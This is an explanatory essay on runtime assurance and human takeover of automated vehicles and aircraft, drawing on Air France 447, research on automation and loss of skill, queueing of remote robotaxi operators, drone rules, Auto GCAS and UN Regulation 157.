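On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The official account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigation authority. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began, leaving two co-pilots in charge. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected.

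An aircraft *stalls* when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

| Time since autopilot disconnected | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Automatic thrust also disconnects; aircraft rolls right | Pilot flying says he has the controls and pulls the nose up |
| About 5 s | Stall warning sounds briefly | Other pilot asks what it is |
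| 11 s | Nose is rising | Other pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | Left-hand speed display is correct again; aircraft has lost about 50 knots | Pilot flying has lowered the nose, but too little to stop the climb |
| 46 s | Stall warning starts again and lasts 54 s | Pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls the nose up |
| About 1 min | All three speed displays agree | Pilot flying keeps pulling |
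| 1 min 37 s | Aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute | Captain returns |
| 4 min 23 s | Aircraft hits the sea | |

The pilot responded almost at once, which makes this an excellent takeover by the usual measure, response time. The original fault lasted only about a minute, but by the time the speed displays agreed again, the aircraft was in a stall from which it never recovered.

BEA considers the pilots' surprise normal for any crew that hears an alarm during a night cruise when little is changing. It attributes the size of the first nose-up input to *startle* (the abrupt physical and emotional reaction to a sudden event) and to a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude. It finds the persistence of the input harder to explain. The aircraft had rolled 8 degrees in two seconds before the pilot touched the stick, and keeping the wings level may have absorbed his attention.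 He had also wanted to climb before the autopilot disconnected, and he may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast.

Without valid speeds, the aircraft's computers had also switched to *alternate law*, a set of control rules that removed the automatic protection against stalling and gave the stick more direct control of roll. One message indicated that protections were lost, but none indicated that the computers had rejected the speed measurements. Another message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast. The other pilot read out the change to alternate law, but the pilot flying may not have understood that the aircraft could now stall.

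The crew also faced other, conflicting indications. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The *flight director*, a pair of green bars that show the pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and came back several times without anyone touching it. Just before the long stall warning began, the bars returned in a new mode that called for a climb, and BEA thinks the pilot probably followed them.

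The stall warning became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of the airflow as invalid and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct response, made the reading valid and started the warning again. At least twice, the pilot apparently responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped. Recovery was already doubtful by then, so this probably didn't cause the crash, but it would have made the stall harder for the returning captain to diagnose.

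Some of this would probably have happened to other crews. In the earlier losses of airspeed in cruise that BEA studied, crews never applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed, and nearly all who heard the stall warning thought it irrelevant. Because those flights had stayed close to their flight paths, the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities believed that the procedure was controlling the risk. They relied on the flights having ended safely and did not check whether crews were making the recovery that the safety case assumed.

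BEA concludes that the safety model relied on two abilities, controlling the flight path and then diagnosing the fault, and that both can fail together. Multiplying the two failure rates, as if they were independent, would therefore understate the risk.

The investigators inferred what the pilots were thinking from voice recordings, control inputs and instrument data, and they had no recording of the right-hand displays. Their explanations of why the pilot kept pulling are therefore less certain than their account of what the aircraft did.

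### Losing skills through disuse

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested which skills suffer when automation does most of the flying. They drew on a 1971 experiment in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their well-learned hand-eye skill but lost much of their ability to remember procedures, keep track of their position and recognise abnormal situations.

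A study tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator with different amounts of automation. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic aids off. Without the autopilot or flight director, the pilots still strayed from the assigned course in only one of 48 cases on arrival. But in one hand-flown version of an abandoned landing, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

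The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer. Only one completed the whole sequence without a significant error. Three descended below the permitted minimum altitude, and six didn't fly the published heading after abandoning the landing.

The researchers also blocked the airspeed measurement, much as ice did on Air France 447. All 16 pilots remarked on the problem and 15 diagnosed it, but 15 also flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Half of them set it off at least four times, and one 13 times. Unlike the Air France pilot, 14 of the 16 lowered the nose at the first warning, although only five added thrust. Recognising a fault is evidently a different skill from flying safely with it, so a test that ends at the diagnosis would not show whether a pilot can fly safely afterwards.

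Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session set off more stall warnings (a correlation of 0.76) and made more navigation errors (0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills by following what the automation does. But the study had only 16 pilots, so the true correlations could be much weaker, and people who concentrate well may do better at everything. Some skills were weak, which fits loss through disuse, but the study can't measure how much anyone had lost because it has no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group from older cockpits.

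A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the video. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 10.5.

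The drop occurred even though the doctors were experienced. But because patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the difference. Doctors may also have searched less carefully because they had come to expect a marker on the screen, and better habits might correct that faster than a true loss of skill. Whether a human backup has lost skill or become less careful hardly matters at the moment of takeover, but it affects which training would help.

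### More automation and worse failures

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in 2014 to study how the *degree of automation* affects people. Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. Its degree rises as it covers more of these stages or does more of the work within one. They ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the degree of automation and performance.

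More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (an average correlation of 0.51) but worse manual performance after it failed (−0.34). It was also associated with lower situation awareness (−0.29). Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Manual performance after a failure seemed to decline much more steeply when automation began to choose actions as well as analyse information (a correlation of −0.90).

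The steep figure deserves caution because it comes from a comparison of six experiments, only two of which measured manual performance after a breakdown, and the same group of researchers ran both. The overall result rests on nine experiments, of which five showed a decline, two showed no relationship and two showed a slight trend in the opposite direction. Most of the 18 experiments used students. Because few reported effect sizes, the analysis counted only whether differences were statistically significant, so it can't be used to predict how many more takeovers would fail.

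Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and found little support for it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the study had too little statistical power, flawed measures and an unsuitable type of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their doubts in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

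Both sides have a point, since a small study that finds no effect can't rule one out, and results from students in simplified tasks don't establish how licensed operators will perform. The dispute matters less for a neural network that flies a helicopter than for a plant with partial automation. The network already chooses and carries out every action, so if the lumberjack effect is real, it would be most severe for the helicopter's operator.

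### Practice and displays

None of this research establishes how often a human backup should practise. US rules let a pilot be inactive for six months before restricting instrument flying, and for almost two years before restricting solo flying by sight. Casner and colleagues recommend some practice without any automatic guidance, because following the flight director by hand probably doesn't keep instrument-reading skills sharp. They also recommend more frequent practice in navigation and fault diagnosis, which pilots could do partly on desktop simulators, but they didn't test a schedule. The pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instruments handled the failures no better than the others, possibly because airline training repeats a few familiar failures.

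The Air France co-pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but that exercise produced none of the messages they later saw, and they had never practised the procedure at high altitude. Their stall exercises took place at about 10,000 feet, and they knew the warning was coming. BEA recommended regular hand-flying exercises that include stalls at high altitude. The reasoning is sound, but the recommendation isn't evidence that the exercises work. Letting people experience automation failures during training has better experimental support, as in the process-control study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used such training, so well-prepared people may do better than those results suggest.

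Better displays also have more support in theory than in trials. A presentation for NASA argues that transparency, meaning displays that help people understand what the automation is doing, can reduce the problems after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues looked for this benefit across their experiments and didn't find it, but they had too few studies to rule it out. BEA asked regulators to consider a direct display of the angle between the wings and the air, which none of the three pilots on flight 447 had. It also criticised the lack of a message about the rejected speeds. A handover display should at least show why the primary has stopped, which functions have stopped with it, and which readings the system has rejected.

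### Handing control back

The primary controller shouldn't resume control merely because the original fault has cleared. On flight 447, the speed readings agreed again after about a minute, but by then the aircraft was in a state no autopilot was designed to handle. The primary can safely take back control only when the cause of the handover is gone, the vehicle is back inside the range in which the primary may operate, and the person knows what the primary will do next.

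On the A330, the crew had to press a button to re-engage the autopilot, while the flight director bars came back automatically. BEA questions that design because pilots tend to believe guidance that disappears and then returns, since its return implies that it is valid again. A busy pilot can also easily miss that the guidance has returned in a different mode.

The person should therefore normally decide when to hand control back, but the system should refuse if the vehicle or the sensors aren't ready. A request is weak evidence that they are ready, since a frightened or exhausted operator may want to be rid of the controls. When two people share the job, they need to agree aloud who has control. On flight 447, one pilot took control without the other's agreement, and the other took it back almost immediately without saying so.

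Control can switch repeatedly when the conditions for handing over to the operator and returning to the primary are nearly the same. Suppose the cargo helicopter's monitor hands over at 50 metres from a ridge and the primary resumes control at 51. In gusty wind, control could then switch back and forth every few seconds. Engineers prevent this with *hysteresis*, which means setting the return threshold well away from the trigger threshold. The primary might resume control only after the helicopter has stayed more than 100 metres from the ridge for a full minute. After a second handover for the same reason, the system could leave the operator in control until landing, as in a latched design.

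A human alternate needs longer gaps between switches than software does. The car in the Leeds simulator resumed control after one minute if it was near the centre of its lane and not drifting much sideways. Drivers took up to 40 seconds to settle, so they could be unsettled for up to two-thirds of each manual minute. The conditions for resuming control also didn't include whether the driver was paying attention again, so the driver could easily be looking away at the next handover.

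Waiting longer to return control to the automation can be less safe, because the person may be the weaker controller. A drowsy driver on a clear road might be better off handing control back to working automation after 20 seconds than driving for another five minutes. The delay has to be long enough to prevent repeated switching, and a tester can set it only by comparing how the person and the primary controller perform in the conditions that follow a handover.

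## One operator for several systems, and operators at a distance

So far, each machine has had its own operator. Companies that run driverless taxis and delivery drones want one operator to serve many vehicles, because they save little if every vehicle still needs its own. That operator usually works remotely. A takeover can then fail because the operator is busy with another vehicle or the data link is slow, even if the operator is rested, attentive and skilled.

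### Waiting for the operator

Suppose one operator serves ten vehicles. Each vehicle sends a request for help once every two hours on average, at random times, and each request takes three minutes to handle on average. The five requests an hour keep the operator busy for fifteen minutes, or a quarter of the time, so one request in four has to wait while the operator helps another vehicle.

In the standard queueing model, where most requests are short and a few are long, the average wait over all requests is

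*W* = *s* × ρ/(1 − ρ)

where *s* is the average handling time and ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. With *s* at three minutes and ρ at 0.25, the average wait is one minute. Since three-quarters of requests don't wait at all, those that do wait take four minutes on average to reach the operator.

| Vehicles | Operator busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
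| 10 | 25% | 1 min | 7% |
| 20 | 50% | 3 min | 22% |
| 30 | 75% | 9 min | 49% |
| 36 | 90% | 27 min | 76% |

An operator of ten vehicles would be idle for three-quarters of the shift, which might lead an employer to add twenty more. The average wait would then be nine times as long. At forty vehicles, the operator would be busy all the time and the queue would keep growing.

A car that has stopped somewhere safe can wait a minute for advice on a route, but a minute is far too long in an emergency that allows ten seconds. Even with ten vehicles, 24% of requests wait more than ten seconds, so in nearly a quarter of such emergencies time would run out before the operator had looked at the problem. The operator could avoid most of this waiting by dropping other work whenever an emergency came in, but if two emergencies coincided, one would still have to wait.

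Sharing a queue among several operators greatly shortens the wait. Ten operators who jointly serve 300 vehicles are each as busy as one operator serving 30 alone, but the average wait falls from nine minutes to about 22 seconds because at least one operator is usually free. If the ten serve 100 vehicles, only about one request in 3,500 has to wait.

### When every vehicle calls at once

These figures assume that the vehicles need help independently of one another. Each vehicle in the example needs help 2.5% of the time, so under this assumption the chance that all ten need help at a given moment is 0.025¹⁰, or about one in ten quadrillion. But a storm, a network fault or an error in their shared software could make all ten need help at once on any day.

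If one operator covers ten vehicles, all ten call for help at once, and each call takes three minutes, the last vehicle waits 27 minutes. Having ten operators share a queue for 100 vehicles helps when calls overlap by chance, but not when a common cause makes all 100 vehicles call at once, because each operator still has ten calls to handle.

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a power outage in San Francisco led many of Waymo's driverless cars to request remote help at about the same time. A fire at a substation had cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, Fortune (2025) reported, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that their plan is safe. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day,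 but the outage also caused a spike in these requests. A backlog formed, and delays in answering some requests added to the congestion. Videos showed cars stopped in the middle of intersections while other drivers swerved around them. Waymo suspended the service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

Waymo did not publish the number of requests or the waiting times, so its account shows that the queue overflowed but not by how much. The company had reason to stress how extraordinary the day was, but its admission that slow answers contributed to the gridlock is credible because it goes against the company's interest.

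The queueing model also leaves out the effect of a waiting vehicle on the others. On a street, a waiting vehicle becomes an obstacle and may cause the car behind it to ask for help too. A commentary published by Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate case.

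Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of confirmation requests, which it had introduced out of caution in its early deployment. It began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. In runtime assurance terms, it moved a trigger threshold to suit the capacity of its remote workers. That should shorten the queue in the next power cut, but whether it makes the cars safer depends on how often the workers' answers had prevented mistakes, which Waymo hasn't said.

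### Switching between vehicles

An operator who turns to a new vehicle has to work out where it is, what it was trying to do and why it needs help. If this adds thirty seconds to each three-minute request, the average wait with ten vehicles rises only from 1 to 1.4 minutes. With thirty vehicles, it rises from 9 minutes to more than 24. The time spent switching could therefore seem negligible in a test with a few vehicles even though it would cause long delays in the full operation.

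To look for the limit, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to new targets, in an experiment published in 2007. With 16 missiles, people did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance starts to fall once an operator is busy about 70% of the time. In the queue example, that point comes at 28 vehicles, when the average wait is already seven minutes. For urgent requests, waiting time therefore limits the number of vehicles more tightly than the operator's workload does.

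Sato and colleagues draw on work by Cummings and others to estimate how many aircraft one person could handle in future air-taxi operations. A person who controls aircraft directly can handle only one, while a person who assigns routes to highly automated aircraft but can't fly them might manage 10 to 15. They stress that the estimate of 10 to 15 comes from tasks that only resemble the planned ones. They give no number for a person who assists only when something goes wrong, and the estimate for route planning doesn't show how many aircraft one person could rescue.

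Automation can reduce an operator's workload. Sato and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which people managed several air and ground vehicles while also handling messages and watching for changes. Participants reported less workload when the automated help adapted to circumstances than when it was fixed or absent. But lower reported workload doesn't mean that an operator can recover a vehicle in time.

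Sharing an operator does improve the operator's readiness in one way. A person with ten vehicles gets ten times as many requests as a person with one, so they get more practice and have less time to get bored. Sato and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which people handled the first automation failure worse than later ones, and an operator with many vehicles gets past that first failure sooner. The benefit is limited if nearly all the requests concern blocked lanes, because answering those doesn't teach the operator to recover a vehicle that is out of control.

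### Advice and control

In *remote advice*, the vehicle's software stays in control, sends a query to a person and determines how to use the answer. In *remote control*, a person steers, brakes or accelerates through the data link. Only the remote controller is an alternate controller in runtime assurance. An adviser supplies information to the primary controller, and something else has to keep the vehicle safe if the adviser never answers.

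In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff, and his office published their replies. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that Aurora's driverless trucks must remain safe if a remote specialist doesn't respond, for example by pulling off the freeway. It is therefore tolerable for requests to wait in a queue. A late answer delays the truck and may block traffic, as in San Francisco, but nobody depends on it to avoid a collision.

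Advisers who wait for requests can't take over unprompted. Waymo says in its letter that its agents don't watch the cars for signs that they should intervene, so they won't learn of a fault that the car doesn't detect. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, cites a study that gives an idea of what is lost without continuous human monitoring. The study covers major aviation incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55% of the incidents, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. These pilots were on board and had followed the whole flight, whereas an adviser may see a vehicle for only a few seconds.

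Neogi and colleagues also warn about arrangements in which one party has the authority to act and another is responsible for the outcome. The responsible party then has the extra task of monitoring the other. If a company held its advisers responsible for what the cars did with their advice, the advisers would have to keep watching each car after answering, and each could serve far fewer cars.

All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would disregard dangerous advice. That protection works well when the vehicle can check the advice itself. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed following a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that path. But a vehicle often asks for help because it can't interpret the scene, and then it may be unable to tell that the answer is wrong. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Markey's office,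 the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. The car's checks did not catch the mistake. Markey's office asks whether the operator lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture, but it has no evidence of either.

Of the seven companies, Tesla gives its remote operators the most direct control. As a last resort, they may drive a car at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a car to move a short distance at 2 mph to get off a fast road, but nobody has used it outside training. In both cases the car must already have stopped, so neither company relies on a remote driver to rescue a moving vehicle.

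### Link delay and missing cues

A remote driver sees delayed video and sends commands that arrive late. If the delay is 250 milliseconds in each direction, a car at 30 metres per second travels 15 metres after the camera records a hazard before even an instant response could take effect. The driver's actual response time adds to that distance.

For a single braking command, the extra half-second is less than a fifth of the average response time in the pooled driving experiments. The delay affects steering more because steering requires constant small corrections. The driver sees the effect of each correction half a second late and may already have made another, so the car can start to weave. Markey's office cites a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It also notes that no research or federal standard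 has established what delay is dangerous for remote advice.

Low speed makes delay much less harmful. During a half-second delay, a car at Tesla's limit of 10 mph moves 2.2 metres, and one at 2 mph moves about 45 centimetres. An operator can reposition a stopped car over a link with far too much delay for motorway driving.

The difference between advice and control also matters in a dispute about Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who make up about half of its remote agents. Their median one-way delay is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for staff in the US. Markey's office considers the longer delay a safety risk. Waymo replies that network distance matters more than geographic distance, and that the car stays in control anyway. An extra tenth of a second would matter to a remote driver but hardly to an adviser who takes several seconds to answer. In either role, the worst delays matter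 more than the median, and Waymo's letter doesn't include them.

A remote operator also loses physical cues that a person on board gets automatically. A safety pilot feels an aircraft lurch or start to vibrate and may react before reading any instrument. The operator of the cargo helicopter would have to spot the same lurch as a tilt of the horizon on a screen that might also be showing several other helicopters. Engineers can add microphones, extra cameras or a seat that moves, but the operator loses all of these cues at once if the link fails.

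### What robotaxi companies have disclosed

The companies' replies to Markey and to his office's follow-up questions provide the most detailed public comparison. The delays below are one-way, and the companies did not all use the same method to measure them.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Link delay | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Not disclosed | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | Advise | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | 7¾ hours |
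| Motional | Advise | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Not disclosed |
| Nuro | Advise | 200 ms | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Advise; drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not disclosed | 7½ hours of active work |
| Waymo | Advise; move a stopped car at 2 mph | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | About 9 hours |
| Zoox | Advise | At worst 333 ms | Not disclosed |

Every company refused to disclose how often its vehicles request help, and Waymo explicitly declined to give its ratio of operators to vehicles. Waymo did say that it has about 70 agents on duty at any time and more than 3,000 cars. That is roughly 43 cars per agent, but some cars are always parked or charging, so the ratio on the road must be lower.

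Waymo's figures also imply an upper limit on how much help its cars receive. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, during which the cars make more than 400,000 paid trips. Even if the agents were never idle, they could spend at most about 1 minute 45 seconds on each trip, including checks on whether a car is clean. That is too little for continuous remote driving, but it would allow anything from a rare question to several short ones per trip. Waymo says that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average and that its cars resolve the vast majority of questions before an agent replies.

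An average of seconds is a poor guide to a day like the one in San Francisco. If 700 cars called at once and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents would need five minutes to clear the queue, assuming every agent could handle every request. Waymo sends some requests only to agents certified for them, which probably improves the answers but splits the agents into smaller pools.

Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% more recently. This shows that the software got better at handling those obstacles, but not that remote interactions became less frequent overall. Zoox describes a more direct way to control the queue of requests. It tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people, moves work to another centre or takes robotaxis out of service. Taking vehicles out of service works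 best before a storm arrives, since a car that is already stuck can't easily leave the road.

### Drones beyond sight

The current US rule on small drones, section 107.35, bars a pilot from operating more than one at a time without a waiver. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* exempts the delivery company Wing from this rule, and another FAA certificate exempts Zipline, which may also fly beyond the pilot's sight. Sunflower Labs, which makes security drones, has permission for one pilot to fly six at once, according to Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver Allowing One Pilot to Fly Up to Six*. The company says that one pilot can support at least 18 installed systems, because each drone flies for at most eight hours a day. Both numbers describe the same workload, so a ratio of drones to pilots is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts drones in the air or drones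 in the fleet.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. *Flight coordinators* would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary, and they would not need a pilot certificate. The proposal sets no fixed number of aircraft per person. According to *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), an operator may not assign a coordinator more aircraft than the coordinator can safely manage "under normal and emergency conditions". Some permits would also cap the fleet, at 100 aircraft for package delivery, but that cap doesn't determine how many people have to watch them.

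The proposal was not yet in force in early December 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* on 3 December that the final version had been under White House review since July and was due by 7 December.

A flexible limit makes sense because a survey drone over empty fields needs less help than a heavy aircraft near a town. But it leaves the company to work out the number, and emergency conditions should count for more in that calculation than normal ones. An operator might easily manage four cargo helicopters on a calm night. If a squall reached all four together and each needed two minutes of the operator's full attention, the last would wait six minutes. The safe number would then be one, unless the other three could fly safely without help while they waited.

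## Automatic protection before, beside and after the human

If each of the four helicopters in the squall could on its own climb clear of the hills and hover, the operator would have minutes for each one instead of seconds. Designers can ask less of a person by letting an automatic alternate act first, limiting what the controls will do while the person uses them, or having the machine act when the person doesn't answer a request.

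### Automatic recovery first

Suppose the cargo helicopter's monitor detects a drift towards a ridge. An automatic alternate climbs above the nearby terrain and hovers. The system calls the operator only after that, and the operator works out what went wrong and decides whether to continue, divert or land. In the earlier car example, a backup with a 0.2-second delay needed 81 metres of warning, while a human needed 315 metres. Putting the automatic alternate first therefore lets the monitor wait longer and raise fewer needless alarms. The two-tier autopilot in the aviation standard uses this order.

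The design works only if the machine can reach a state in which it can safely wait. Hobbs and colleagues call a collection of such states a *backup set*. A car can stop, an aeroplane can circle, and a spacecraft can stay in an orbit that keeps it clear of others. Some of these states can be held only for a limited time. If a hovering helicopter has ten minutes of fuel beyond what it needs to land, the operator has at most ten minutes to respond.

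The automatic alternate also protects only against hazards that its monitor detects. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a safety layer for cars that find obstacles with machine learning. The layer uses a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm, which is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* whenever

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of 0.01 for *k* and 0.1 metres for *b*, the guarantee covers an object 1.5 metres tall out to 140 metres, but one half a metre tall only out to 40. A car that starts braking at 6 metres per second squared after 0.2 seconds could then travel at no more than about 21 metres per second (75 km/h) if it had to stop for the lower object.

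The original layer detects obstacles but does not identify them, and its only response is a full stop. Bansal and colleagues try to avoid needless stops by first sending the violated limits back to the machine-learning software and requesting a new plan. The layer overrides the software only if the new plan fails the same check. It would still not intervene if the car turned the wrong way into an empty one-way street.

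Engineers can add a monitor for each further hazard, but the monitors' responses may then conflict. A terrain monitor might call for a climb while an air traffic monitor calls for a descent. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, describe a NASA design for a small drone that resolves such conflicts by dealing with the worst consequence first. The design can put safety before the mission, and human life before the aircraft. They prefer several simple monitors to one complex one because simple monitors are easier to verify. Their diagram of the test aircraft still includes a radio for a safety pilot.

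### Limits on the controls

An automatic layer can also work alongside the person, by changing a command only as much as safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that search the safe commands for the one closest to what the primary controller, which may be a human, has requested. For the car approaching an obstacle, such a filter could allow any acceleration *u* that satisfies

*u* ≤ γ(2*ad* − *v*²)/(2*v*) − *a*

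where *d* is the distance, *v* the speed, *a* the maximum braking and γ a setting for how gradually the limit tightens. The quantity in brackets reaches zero at the edge of the recoverable states. With *a* at 6 metres per second squared and γ at 0.5 per second, a driver at 30 metres per second may still accelerate slightly at 150 metres from the obstacle. At 135 metres the driver may only hold that speed. A car still going that fast at 100 metres would have to brake at 3.5 metres per second squared, and at 75 metres it would have to brake fully.

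Under this arrangement, the person keeps practising and doesn't have to take over suddenly. But the limit starts to act much earlier than an automatic brake that waits until the last safe moment, and it may restrict a driver who was about to steer around the obstacle. People can also come to rely on a limit without knowing when it applies. The computers on Air France 447 withdrew the stall protection just when the pilot needed it, and he may not have realised it was gone. A faulty sensor can also make the automation counteract a person's correct inputs, as happened with MCAS on the 737 MAX, although MCAS did more than limit the pilot's commands.

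Test programmes use limits to give a human backup more time. *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023) describes two aircraft at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, a Learjet and the X-62A VISTA, that fly experimental autonomy software inside an envelope set smaller than the aircraft's physical limits. If the software leaves this envelope, the system switches control to a human pilot, who still has some margin before reaching those limits. The smaller envelope also narrows the range of conditions in which the software can fly.

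### Auto GCAS

In fighter aircraft, the pilot is the primary controller and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is the backup. According to DefenceTalk (2012), US Air Force F-16s flew into the ground 34 times between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people. Often the aircraft was working, but the pilot had lost track of the ground or passed out.

The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now. It compares that path with a stored terrain map, adds a safety buffer, and starts the recovery when the two meet. On the F-16, the recovery is always to roll until the wings are level, then pull up at 5 g. Having only one manoeuvre makes the system easier to verify, and pilots trust it more readily because they would do the same themselves. The system returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

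A rough calculation shows why it can wait so long. An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and a constant 400 knots loses about 300 metres of height in a 5 g pull-up, plus nearly 150 metres for each second before the pull-up begins. Adding the four seconds that the autopilot rules allow for a pilot would move the trigger almost 600 metres higher. A fighter pilot flying low on purpose would then set off the system all the time.

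The designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. The system therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose smaller buffers for low flying or switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single false recovery would lead pilots to switch it off. Intervening late probably saves more lives than a larger margin would, because pilots are more likely to leave the system on, even though each recovery has less room for error.

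In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds.

| Altitude | Event |
|---|---|
| Over 17,000 ft | The turn becomes a dive |
| 12,500 ft | The instructor, in another aircraft, radios an order to recover |
| 11,000 ft | A cockpit voice has just called "altitude"; the instructor repeats the order |
| 9,000 ft | The instructor shouts the order a third time; Auto GCAS takes control |
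| About 8,000 ft | The cockpit voice says "pull up" |

The aircraft levelled off less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At its average speed during the fall, it would have hit the ground in little more than three seconds. The alarm worked and the instructor noticed the problem early, but neither could help unless the unconscious pilot woke up. A second person with no control of the machine can't replace an automatic recovery.

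Castrejon credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 lives and 12 aircraft by June 2023, less than nine years after it entered service. That is about 1.5 lives a year, close to the 1.8 deaths a year from F-16s flying into the ground before the system existed, so the claim is plausible. The comparison is loose because the fleets changed and the later count isn't limited to the F-16. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, estimates in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it can prevent 98% of such crashes. A count of rescues can't confirm that figure because it leaves out needless recoveries and crashes the system failed to prevent. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, which suggests it finds the record convincing.

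Auto GCAS has advantages that a backup for a self-driving car lacks. The ground doesn't move, maps show where it is, and pulling up is nearly always right. But Auto GCAS handles only the next few seconds, then returns control to a pilot who may still be unconscious. Garmin's Autoland, for small civil aircraft, can handle the rest of the flight. Any passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. It then chooses an airport, contacts air traffic control and lands. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in an actual emergency, which ended in a safe landing. One success is too few to estimate a success rate, so the case for Autoland still rests on its certification tests.

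### Ten seconds to respond

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, governs *automated lane keeping systems*, which drive a car on a motorway while the driver looks away from the road. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted automatic lane changes. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a *transition demand*.

| Time since the demand | What happens if the driver doesn't respond |
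|---|---|
| 0 s | The car warns the driver and keeps driving |
| By 4 s | The warning escalates and includes something the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | A minimal risk manoeuvre starts, with the hazard lights on |
| Standstill | The car stays put until someone drives it manually |

During the manoeuvre, the car slows in its lane, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Amended versions of the regulation also allow some systems to change lanes. A car at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres during the ten seconds and another 160 metres while braking. For a planned event such as a motorway exit, the system must issue the demand early enough for the whole sequence to finish before the car gets there. After a severe failure, the manoeuvre may start immediately.

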